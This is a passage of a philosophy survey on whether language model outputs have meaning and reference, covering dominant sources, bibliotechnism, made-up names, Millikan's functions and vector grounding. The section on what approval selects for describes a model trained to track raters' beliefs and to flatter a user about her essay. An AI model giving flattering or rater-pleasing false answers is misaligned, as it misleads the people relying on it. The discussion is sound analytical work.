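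Williamson's original principle doesn't have this consequence, because the journalists at such a newspaper may know much that they don't print. The difficulty arises when we count only the audience's knowledge. Cappelen and Dever can avoid it by using the principle to choose a general theory, such as the one about dominant sources, which then assigns content to unreliable outputs as well as reliable ones. This reply answers Kim only if some machines are reliable enough for the choice of theory to affect what people know.

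### "Muhammad" and the dominant source

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first object that a language model has nothing like a mental file. To have information about Peano, a system must encode it, and they hold that a model's vectors encode only relations between tokens. The Texas features that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku make this claim hard to maintain. But those features might concern only the word "Texas", so Cappelen and Dever can't use them to prove that the model has a file about the place without relying on their own theory of reference.

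Cappelen and Dever could give up the file and say that a name in a model's output denotes the dominant source of that name in the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If a model has a single vector for the name, then either the name has no dominant source and refers to nobody, or its dominant source is someone famous, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. In the second case, the name refers to Ali even when the output gives another Muhammad his credit score.

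This is a good objection to assigning one source to each spelling. But the model's later vectors for "Muhammad" vary with the context, and Cappelen and Dever can take the rest of the conversation into account. Suppose a bank's chatbot retrieves the record of a customer called Muhammad and reports that his score is 700. The number came from the record, whose dominant source is the customer. Nothing in the answer comes from the boxer, even if he is the source of most of what the model learned about the name in training.

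This reply requires Cappelen and Dever to extend their principle from training to information that arrives during use, as they do for Lucie. They also need a way to tell which information is the source of a particular output. This is easy when a chatbot has just retrieved one customer's record, but much harder when someone asks for a sentence containing the name "Muhammad" and the chatbot outputs "Muhammad went to the market". That sentence may well be about nobody, which is what we would think if a teacher had made it up as an example. The objection therefore shows that some uses of a shared name lack a dominant source, but not that all do.

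### Causes, evidence and content

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper worry is that an effect doesn't represent something merely because that thing caused it. A puddle, for example, isn't about the rain. If a model's vectors carry no information, a vector doesn't represent Peano just because Peano is its dominant cause. Cappelen and Dever also require an output to apply a category to something and to have the function of guiding judgement. But a doctor can use a patient's rash to guide a judgement too, and the rash doesn't have the content that the patient has measles.

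This leads to a rival view, which Cappelen and Dever discuss at the end of their book and call "No-Content-Just-Evidence". On this view, SmartCredit's output is evidence about Lucie in the same way that a rash is evidence of measles. It has no content, so it can't be false, though it can still mislead the bank. Nikhil Mahant's review, also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, says the book's essential premise is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. A defender of the rival view can accept that the outputs seem to have contents but deny that they do.

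Cappelen and Dever raise three difficulties for the rival view. A change to an input so small that a person might not notice it can completely change a network's output. Training data may be biased. And if a program's outputs have matched the facts so far only by coincidence, that is no reason to trust them in new cases. These are good reasons to be careful with the evidence, but they don't show that the outputs have content. A doctor also needs to know whether a rash is a reliable sign in patients unlike those she has seen, and she can investigate this without supposing that rashes have content.

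Cappelen and Dever have a better argument about explanations. Lucie wants the bank's reasons for refusing her a loan, and reasons have content. Her low income can be a reason for refusal only as a fact or supposed fact. If SmartCredit's output and the steps leading to it have no content, the program can have caused the refusal without giving the bank any reason for it. A defender of the rival view could reply that the reason belongs to the bank, which inferred from the score that Lucie would probably default. This reply is less natural for a chatbot that writes "We have declined your application because your income is too low", because the explanation is part of the output.

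Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Cappelen and Dever about how readers should choose between interpretations. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader should take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be obviously false and the reader would learn nothing. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard this as advice on how to pretend that the output means something. They say they don't see what motivates the further claim that the most useful interpretation is correct.

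Williamson's reason for that claim, in the case of people, was that minds are by nature directed at knowledge. That reason doesn't apply when the knowledge belongs to someone else. We can learn about past rainfall from tree rings, but that doesn't make the rings statements about rain. The most promising reply for Cappelen and Dever is that engineers build programs like SmartCredit to inform people, whereas nobody builds trees for that purpose. Mścisławski criticises them for assuming that AI systems have intentional designers while human beings don't, but this reply requires only that AI systems have them. The reply fits SmartCredit better than a chatbot, which companies also build to entertain and please. It also brings the designers' intentions back into the explanation, though not as a condition the machine itself must meet.

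## Meaning inherited by copying or by design

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has derived meaning. So do a bank's form letter, in which a computer fills in the customer's name and balance, and an electronic sign at a railway station that shows a delay. Few people dispute that all three have meaning, and some philosophers think a chatbot's text has meaning in the same way.

The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1980 that our tools are extensions of our purposes, which is why we find it natural to describe them as if they had thoughts. In 1981 John Haugeland explained how to interpret a machine that manipulates symbols by fixed rules. We look for a way to assign meanings to its outputs so that they consistently make sense, given its earlier inputs and outputs. The station sign is easy to interpret this way because its engineers made it display "12 minutes late" only when the railway's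 data record a delay of 12 minutes.

Stone and Stojnić accept this explanation for traditional programs, including ones that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast. The designers don't have to think of each reader. The "you" in a form letter refers to a customer they have never met, just as the "you" on a billboard saying "Jesus loves you" refers to whoever drives past. But Stone and Stojnić deny that designers' intentions can determine what a chatbot's particular sentences mean. A traditional program starts with data, and its designers decided how it would put that data into words. A chatbot generally has no such data, and its choice of words comes from training. A chatbot that looks up a train and reports the delay is more like the station sign, but no engineer decided which sentence it would use.

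### Libraries and new sentences

If the designers don't supply the meaning, perhaps the people who wrote the training text do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already written. Their version, which they call "bibliotechnism", adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They say that an inscription has basic meaning if an agent with these attitudes produced it directly. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's output has only derived meaning, if it has any.

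Meaning is easiest to explain in exact copies. If a page of a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet. Their causal connection to the author's page is enough, even though nobody meant to copy the page. But language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, and these sentences have no original from which to inherit their meaning as a whole.

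Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through simpler programs. One of them picks single words at random from a large body of text and prints copies. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, because it is a copy of somebody's use of the name. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string has no meaning as a whole, because the words came out in that order by accident.

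A second program replaces the names in a sentence somebody wrote with other names from the text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald consider this sentence meaningful and false, even if nobody has thought of it before. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, but the program reliably preserves the sentence's grammatical structure.

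A language model would have to preserve more than grammar, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that it has to preserve intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it according to the conventions of English. An intelligible string can be false, like "Shakespeare was born in 2023", and an inscription of one can be meaningless, as when the wind traces a sentence in sand. On their view, a model's new sentence is meaningful if its words are copies of words that people used and the model combines them in a way that is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text.

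Their rough test for causal sensitivity has two parts:

1. If the training text had a certain property, would the outputs reliably have it?
2. If the training text lacked the property, would the outputs reliably lack it?

Language models pass this test for intelligibility. Models trained on ordinary writing nearly always produce text that makes sense, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A typewriter that follows the letter frequencies of English fails the first part of the test, because it types gibberish even when its source text makes sense.

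On this account, whether an output means anything seems, surprisingly, to depend partly on what the program would print on other occasions. An in-between program that chooses each word based only on the previous word might print "Shakespeare wrote plays". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this is a meaningful sentence, because "Shakespeare" influenced "plays" only through "wrote". Yet they count the name-replacing program's "Plato was born in 1564" as meaningful, even though the name had no influence on the date. The relevant difference seems to be that the name-replacing program always prints a sentence, while the other program often prints nonsense.

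### The dilemma and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail does, and that someone who copied out *Silent Spring* carelessly enough would lose what Carson meant. They use a dilemma about what it is to understand a string to argue that intelligibility can't extend derived meaning to a model's new sentences.

If a reader can understand a string without sharing its producer's interpretation, then intelligibility is easy to achieve, since any string fits the conventions of infinitely many possible languages. Intelligibility would then show only that readers can give the output an ersatz meaning. If understanding does require a shared interpretation, then nobody can understand a model's outputs, because a model without communicative intentions has no interpretation for the reader to share.

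Lederman and Mahowald can accept the first alternative. They never claimed that intelligibility was enough for meaning, and they were concerned with intelligibility in English, the language of the people whose words the model reuses. If the second alternative required the reader to agree with the machine, it would exclude photocopies, so it must allow her to agree with someone further back, such as Carson. A new sentence has no single author of this kind, but a reader can still agree with other English speakers about what its words and grammar contribute, which is how people understand most sentences they read or hear. This agreement doesn't help her choose between two readings that English allows, so the dilemma is stronger for ambiguous sentences.

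Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistical properties of the text stayed the same, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs.

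In this example, the training text has a different meaning, but both it and the model's outputs would still make sense to speakers of English*. The model would therefore still pass Lederman and Mahowald's test.

A photocopier would also have produced the same copies if Carson had written the same letters in English*, because it responds only to light and dark on the page. If insensitivity to meaning deprived a model's outputs of meaning, it would do the same to photocopies, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept are meaningful. They could answer that the copier only had to reproduce words Carson had already put in order, whereas a model puts words in a new order and so needs some grasp of what they mean. But the name-replacing program has no such grasp, and its output "Plato was born in 1564" still seems to be false.

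Besides, externalists expect cases in which the weights are the same but the meanings differ. Twin Earth is a mild version of the English* example. A model trained there could have the same weights as one trained here, but an externalist would say that its word "water" refers to XYZ.

Most changes in meaning would also change the text. If English speakers used "born" to mean *buried*, their books would say that Shakespeare was "born" in 1616, and a model trained on them would give that year too. What people mean therefore affects a model by affecting what they write. The text would stay the same only if the meanings in English* were rearranged so that people still had reason to write all the same sentences. Such rearrangements also raise a problem for human speech.

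Jessica Pepp also argues that a model's words can refer although the model intends nothing. Her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Keith Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of description theories of names, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye group it with the view that models are like copying devices. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she uses Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist semantics, on which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and consumerist semantics, on which they get it from the language, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp argues that human speech has both kinds of meaning and that a model's text has only the second, so the text's meaning is different from that of human speech but is not an illusion. This works for words already in English, but it is less clear what it implies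 for a name that a model has just made up, since the name has no meaning in the language yet.

### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald think that made-up names are a serious problem for their own defence of bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. The output described "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century author of a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy who grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the name was new, the training text contained no earlier use of it for him that GPT-4 could copy.

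They think a second task makes the problem clearer. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then uses those names to describe the picture. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before.

Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways human intentions could give the new names their reference. They doubt that preference tuning is essential, because they expect models without it could do these tasks well enough. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the text, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer to Robespierre if a program had produced the prompt by stringing together random words. That judgment is uncertain, because on their own account such a prompt would not be a request.

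They consider readers the most promising source of meaning, but they worry that if readers can supply it, too many things will count as meaningful. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word. The same objection applies to Cappelen and Dever's principle about the interpreter's knowledge.

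The simplest solution, according to Lederman and Mahowald, is that GPT-4 has intentions. On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something, and GPT-4 may have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, which they trace to Davidson and Daniel Dennett and which holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and makes them easy to work out. For example, if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can expect it to describe Lu as someone who reads French and holds office hours. It is much easier to predict this by supposing that the model believes the user than by calculating it from the weights.

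Lederman and Mahowald's argument relies heavily on interpretationism, which doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state. They conclude only that made-up names are some evidence that models have attitudes, and they have some sympathy for the view that these names mean nothing. Someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an intention, which requires an internal state, could agree that talk of GPT-4's intentions predicts its behaviour and still ask whether anything inside it represented Robespierre before it produced the name. Researchers could investigate this as they investigated the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

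Stone and Stojnić explain the new names without attributing any attitudes to the model. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and produces much the same text about Marion Starlight, but who is thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, and misremembers the facts. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre. In another game, the friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker". Ted is the rooster even though the friend meant to name them the other way round. On their view, what a new name refers to depends on the circumstances in which someone introduces it and on linguistic rules for interpreting the sentences that introduce it.

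The Ted and Fred example is convincing because the sentence itself specifies which animal has which name. The Barras example is less convincing. If the friend announced at the end that Marion Starlight was Barras, the other players would complain that the clues were wrong, since Barras survived the Thermidorian Reaction and had helped to bring Robespierre down. They would be taking the clues as false statements about Barras, just as Luke's message is a false statement about Peano. The clues also may not single out Robespierre, since most of them fit Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day.

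The name may still have derived reference. "Marion Starlight" has no earlier uses, but if the information that GPT-4 attached to it came mainly from what people had written about Robespierre, then he, and not Saint-Just, is the dominant source of that information in Cappelen and Dever's sense. The new name would get its reference from the description, whose words already had meanings. The same explanation could work for the picture. If the model's text describes "Bob" as the circle on the left, then "circle" and "left" have their usual meanings, and the picture determines which circle that is.

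This leaves open whether a text can introduce a name if nobody intends to introduce one. Software often does something similar. A bank's computer may give a new customer an account number that no person has thought of. The number refers to her account because people at the bank set up a system for numbering accounts, which suggests that designers' intentions matter.

### What the designers intended

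Wheeler (2025) argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. He draws an analogy with a bank's messages. Samuel Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When a message from Bank of America begins "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. Wheeler explains this by the shared intention of the bank and its customers that the name in such a message should refer to a particular customer. He also compares ChatGPT to a thermostat, which has no intentions but gives a true reading when it works as its makers intended.

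Wheeler rejects Koch's view that training makes a model's names continue people's earlier uses of them. He says that a model takes only the probabilities of word sequences from its training text. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. But a language model can go on to use Kant's vocabulary as Kant did, which a person who had only counted the "and"s couldn't do. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because at best they summarise what people have published about language models.

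His account does offer a reply to Stone and Stojnić, because designers can intend something general without deciding what each sentence will say. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a very precise thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has ever thought about. The reading refers to that temperature because the maker intended every reading to work this way. ChatGPT's designers could similarly have intended it to answer English questions in English, and the conventions of English would then determine what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" says. But this general intention would not determine which essays "those pieces" refers to. ChatGPT's engineers wrote no procedure for connecting that phrase with particular essays, like the bank's procedure for connecting each "Samuel" with a customer.

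Lederman and Mahowald doubt that design alone can explain why a model's outputs have meaning. They imagine one team building a model to measure how probable sentences are and another building the same model to use as a chatbot. They find it odd to say that only the second team's model could produce meaningful text. Wheeler could reply that purposes often make this kind of difference. For example, a coin differs from a scrap of metal of the same shape because a mint made the coin as money.

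Wheeler considers an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without any training on human writing, and denies that it would state truths. But this duplicate lacks both a history of training and a designer, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. A better test would be a model trained by mistake. If a faulty script started a training run on an archive of English newspapers, the resulting model's words would have the same kind of history as ChatGPT's, even though nobody ever intended it to answer questions.

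Such a history seems to be enough for a copy to inherit meaning. If someone leans a newspaper against wet paint, the ink may leave a legible headline on the wall in mirror writing. The headline means what it meant in the newspaper, though nobody designed the wall to copy anything. The accidental model would produce new sentences, but it would have taken its words and its ways of combining them from the people who wrote the archive, which is all that Lederman and Mahowald's account requires. If design intentions are necessary, the model's sentences would mean nothing until somebody decided to use it as a chatbot, and from then on the same sentences would be true or false.

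## Meaning from function and practice

A thing can have a function even if nobody designed it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive and breed. Some philosophers explain meaning through functions of this kind, which come from a history of selection. If they are right, even a language model that someone trained by mistake could produce meaningful sentences.

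### Theories of language and theories of thought

Grindrod thinks philosophers have often judged language models by a theory of thought when they should have used a theory of linguistic meaning. A theory of thought explains how an internal state, such as a perception or a memory, comes to be about something. A theory of linguistic meaning explains how words, and particular uses of them, come to mean what they do. Someone who uses a word can rely on an existing language, whereas a frog that sees a fly has nothing similar to rely on.

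Theories of thought and theories of language can therefore disagree about the same output. According to one popular theory of thought, a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has mistaken the dirt for a fly, because its visual system evolved for catching flies. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict missing words gives a model any such function directed at the world. He concludes that, on this theory, the model probably has no states about Madrid, but he denies that this makes the word "Madrid" in its output meaningless. He prefers to apply theories of language because chatbots use words and their skill with words prompted the question.

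The meaning of people's words also depends on more than what is in their heads, as with Putnam's "elm", so this approach need not mean changing the standard to suit language models. A more serious difficulty is that some theories of language, such as Kripke's, require the speaker to have certain intentions, which brings back the question about thought. Grindrod therefore looks for theories without this requirement.

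### Producers and consumers of a name

He takes the first from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community publicly associates with the name's bearer. Some of the information may be false. Producers are people who can recognise the bearer and deal with it directly, so they can add to the information. Consumers have no such contact and rely on the existing information when they use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still use it to refer to Aristotle.

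Grindrod classes language models as consumers. A model can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand its answers, which shows that it has stored a great deal of what people say about him. Grindrod also cites studies in which early models such as BERT and GPT-2 showed promise at recognising what kinds of things names stand for, such as the person, the place and the organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". His account also explains why sceptics feel that something is missing. The practices that models join would not exist without people who have met the bearers of the names.

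Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, which Evans needed mainly for signs with more than one meaning. Without it, the account explains how a model can use the name "Aristotle", but not why a particular output is about the philosopher rather than the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis.

Grindrod also says that models are only ever consumers, but this is less clear for systems with cameras. Suppose a woman tells her household robot that her dog is called Biscuit. The robot picks the dog out on later days and one morning reports that Biscuit is limping. It has added information about Biscuit through its own contact with the dog, which is what producers do. The objection that the robot doesn't really recognise Biscuit relies on a theory of thought.

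### How a word gets a function

Grindrod's second theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who has developed it since the 1980s. A gardener uses the word "frost" to warn her neighbour, and he covers his seedlings. Another night he warns her. Both benefit, which helps to explain why they keep using the word this way and why their children pick it up. Millikan calls an effect that keeps speakers and hearers using a word its stabilising function. The word is a convention because a different sound would have worked equally well.

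A particular use of a word can have a function it fails to perform, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. If a forecaster predicts frost and the night stays mild, the word "frost" in the forecast still meant frost.

A hammer has a function but doesn't mean anything, so Millikan adds that a meaningful item performs its function through a mapping between itself and the world. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. A declarative sentence has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and it does this by corresponding to a possible state of affairs. This correspondence gives the sentence its truth conditions.

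The people who wrote a model's training text, such as gardening columns and weather reports, used "frost" to tell readers about frost. Training makes the model likely to produce the word in the contexts where people used it. When a user asks whether to bring her lemon tree indoors, the chatbot looks up a forecast of minus three degrees and answers, "Yes, expect frost tonight." The word appears in the answer because people had often used it to tell one another about frost, which would not be true if an ant happened to trace the same word. As Grindrod reads Millikan, this history of use gives the chatbot's word its usual meaning, whether or not the model has any mental states.

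Grindrod says the same of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, because he thinks its analysis is too shallow for a word's function to explain the output. But when this program prints "frost" after "ground", it does so because people found "ground frost" a useful phrase, so it differs from a chatbot in degree rather than in kind.

Another question is what the speaker gains from giving the warning. The gardener benefits because her neighbour will warn her another time, but the chatbot gains nothing by saving a lemon tree. Perhaps the company that runs the chatbot takes the speaker's place as the one who benefits, since it keeps models in service if customers find them useful. Or perhaps the word acquired its function among people long ago and the model only continues their use. The second answer is simpler, and it also covers a model trained by mistake, which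 has no customers.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for meaning inside the model, the approach that Grindrod rejects. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains characters with more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad thought AI programs that manipulated symbols by rules were in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's vectors could be about anything without a human interpreting them.

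People use the word "grounding" for several things that might help, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it represents, such as the word "dog" with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations from perception and movement, such as the sight of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
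- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure that they understand "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, with an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may be just their inferential role. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which leaves open what the second one is about.

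Their 2023 draft used a thought experiment to show why adding pictures and sounds would not be enough. In it, millions of people receive brain implants at birth that record everything they see, hear and do. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs, but, like a language model, it would have handled only records of other creatures' contact with the world.

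The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal relation to something in the world, so that it carries information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The causal relation is not enough by itself, because smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Some cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so when an optical illusion activates them, they represent an edge that isn't there.

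Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models meet the causal condition through text, much as people today are connected to Aristotle through books. The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining appears to select only for predicting the next token.

### Which stages of training could supply a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preference tuning. If people reward factual accuracy, among other things, training preserves internal states that help the model give accurate answers. These states help because they carry information about the facts, and carrying that information becomes their function. They can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, just as edge detectors can have theirs despite occasional errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this conclusion to subjects on which tuning emphasised accuracy.

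Grindrod objected to the 2023 draft that pretraining is responsible for most of what is impressive about models, so it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal stage of training, made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a 2026 blog post about their paper that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do. The objection was doubtful anyway, because a small change can give something a new function, as when a few pencil marks turn a stick into a ruler.

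More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining alone may be enough in some domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded which squares were empty and which held each player's discs. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that when they changed one of these states to represent a disc as the other player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

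Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position. A state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the text, and it is hard to say which of the two training selected it for. If someone recording a game writes down the wrong square, the text no longer matches the board. The players' later moves still depend on where the disc really is, so a model that could detect the mistake would predict those moves better. This gives pretraining some tendency to select for tracking the game itself, but the tendency would be much weaker for most subjects, where a common mistake in print usually leads to more text repeating it.

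### Training through action

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a body is either necessary or sufficient for reference, although a robot's mistakes can have consequences that no text records. If engineers attach an already trained language model to a robot only to turn spoken requests into commands for another system, the fact that the other system picks up cups does not help the model's word "cup" refer to cups.

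In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this from newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these systems jointly on images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of the resulting internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result. For example, if the state that represents a cup's position is wrong, the robot fails to grasp the cup.

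This argument is stronger if the training rewards picking up the cup, because the cup itself then helps to determine which states survive. A model rewarded only for matching the movements in a recorded demonstration is again predicting a record, though one of movements that usually succeeded. Practice with cups also does little to give meaning to a word like "inflation", which the same system would still have to learn from text.

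### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this debate has focused too much on single links between a word and a thing. We judge whether someone is talking about Paris by what they can do with the name, such as describing the city, accepting corrections, keeping to the subject and distinguishing the city from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A model can have at most a derivative profile, inherited from text that people produced in their dealings with the city.

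Rhee's paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of its own, but it does describe how training could build such a profile. Before each word, the model gives every candidate *v* a score *z*ᵥ and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ᵥ. If *L* is the training error, then

∂L/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1 for the word that actually came next

∂L/∂zᵥ = pᵥ for every other word

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model, just before the last word, gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. The derivative is −0.3 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas". Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the error, so it pushes "France" up and "Texas" down a third as much. After "Paris," in an article about Texan towns, it pushes "Texas" up and "France" down. Over many such sentences, the model learns to continue the name differently in different contexts.

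Rhee relies on other researchers' experiments for evidence that models contain profiles. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model towards writing about the bridge. Dai and colleagues found neurons in BERT that helped it state particular facts, and explored using them to update or erase those facts. Rhee argues that a fact is not tied to one string if a model can produce it in response to several wordings. A 2026 study of emotion concepts found internal patterns that influenced a model's behaviour when researchers strengthened them. Rhee takes this to mean that profiles also include attitudes, but does not suggest that the model feels anything.

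These results, like the experiment with the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, don't show what makes an internal state be about a thing rather than just the words for it. Rhee accepts that any reference the model has comes from people's dealings with the world. On this view, a profile helps explain how a model uses the reference it has inherited, but having a profile could not create that reference.

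### What approval selects for

People who rate a model's answers can only reward what they believe to be true. Suppose they rate answers to 100 questions, and are right about 95 of them but share a popular misconception about each of the other five. A model that always gave the true answer would win approval 95 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win it 100 times. Training will favour the second strategy if it emerges. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning, the internal states that produce it would then have the function of tracking what raters believe.

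A false answer that convinces a rater earns the same reward as a true one, so the reward doesn't show that these states are for tracking the truth and go wrong when an answer is false. The frog does go wrong with the dirt, because dirt doesn't feed it and only flies explain why frogs with such eyes survived. The comparison with the frog works better when mistakes go unrewarded, for example when a program checks a proof or a robot has to lift a cup.

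Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that what a model represents may be partly "alien", because it may track features of the world that matter for reward without categorizing things as people do. They also hold that an output with grounded states behind it gets its meaning from those states, so users could misinterpret it. Suppose a chatbot writes "Your essay is original" because raters preferred praise, and the state behind the sentence tracks only what the user would like to hear. Taken together, the two claims could imply that the sentence means the user would like to hear that her essay is original, in which case it might be true even if the essay is unoriginal.

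Millikan's theory avoids this result. "Original" appears in the sentence because people have long used it to describe things as original, and a period of preference tuning adds little to that history. The word's usual function also explains why the compliment pleases the user. If "original" meant only that she would enjoy reading the essay, she would have no reason to be pleased. A model trained to flatter therefore relies on the ordinary meanings of words, as human flatterers do, and its sentence is false if the essay is not original.

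Enough flattery could eventually change the meaning of "original". People have called so many ordinary things "awesome" that hearers no longer expect to feel awe. But a word's stabilising function depends on hearers as well as speakers, so "original" would lose its meaning only if readers stopped taking it as a description.

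## Settling ambiguity and context when no speaker can be asked

Even if the words in a chatbot's output have their usual meanings, many sentences can be read in more than one way. When a friend writes such a sentence, we can ask her what she meant. A chatbot will also answer that question, but its answer may not describe anything that was true of it when it produced the sentence.

### Four kinds of gap

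Hattiangadi and Schoubye give examples of sentences with more than one reading. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, because "bat" has two unrelated senses. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" has two grammatical structures. If "with the briefcase" belongs with "hit", Frank used the briefcase as a weapon, and if it belongs with "the boy", the boy was carrying it. "Malik is quite tall" doesn't specify whom Malik, who is five, is being compared with.

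Their main example with pronouns is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either pronoun can stand for either woman, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 readings:

| "She" | "her" | The second sentence is true if |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya | Maya was wearing her own red glasses |
| Sita | Sita | Sita was wearing her own red glasses |
| Maya | Sita | Maya was wearing Sita's red glasses |
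| Sita | Maya | Sita was wearing Maya's red glasses |

More than one of these readings can be true at once. If each woman was wearing her own red glasses, the first two are true, and if they had swapped glasses, the last two are. If the conversation had also mentioned a third woman, each pronoun would have three candidates and there would be nine readings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that none of the four readings is ruled out even if chatbots, because they can't point at anything, can use pronouns only for things the text has mentioned. All four readings are about women the text has mentioned.

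### What the producer had in mind

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a speaker's intention determines which reading of an ambiguous sentence is correct. They imagine that Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said was false, even though her listeners had every reason to choose the reading that made it true. They also point out that it would be very odd for Sita to say the sentence if she knew only that the thing was one kind of bat or the other.

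The first case is persuasive for words with two senses, but speakers' intentions are often less precise. A babysitter who says that Malik is quite tall may never have decided whether she is comparing him with five-year-old boys, all five-year-olds or the children she looks after. This usually doesn't matter, because the sentence is true on each comparison. If it were true on only some of them, her intention might not settle what she said.

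In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which sense the speaker intended, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They hold that the first speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, and that she may not know what that is. Chatbots often repeat other people's words too, and if one quotes an email about a bat, the writer's intention could determine the sense of "bat" in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that Sita defers to the first speaker and a chatbot can't. But they accept that a photocopy keeps the meaning of its original, and a word-for-word quotation is hard to distinguish from a photocopy.

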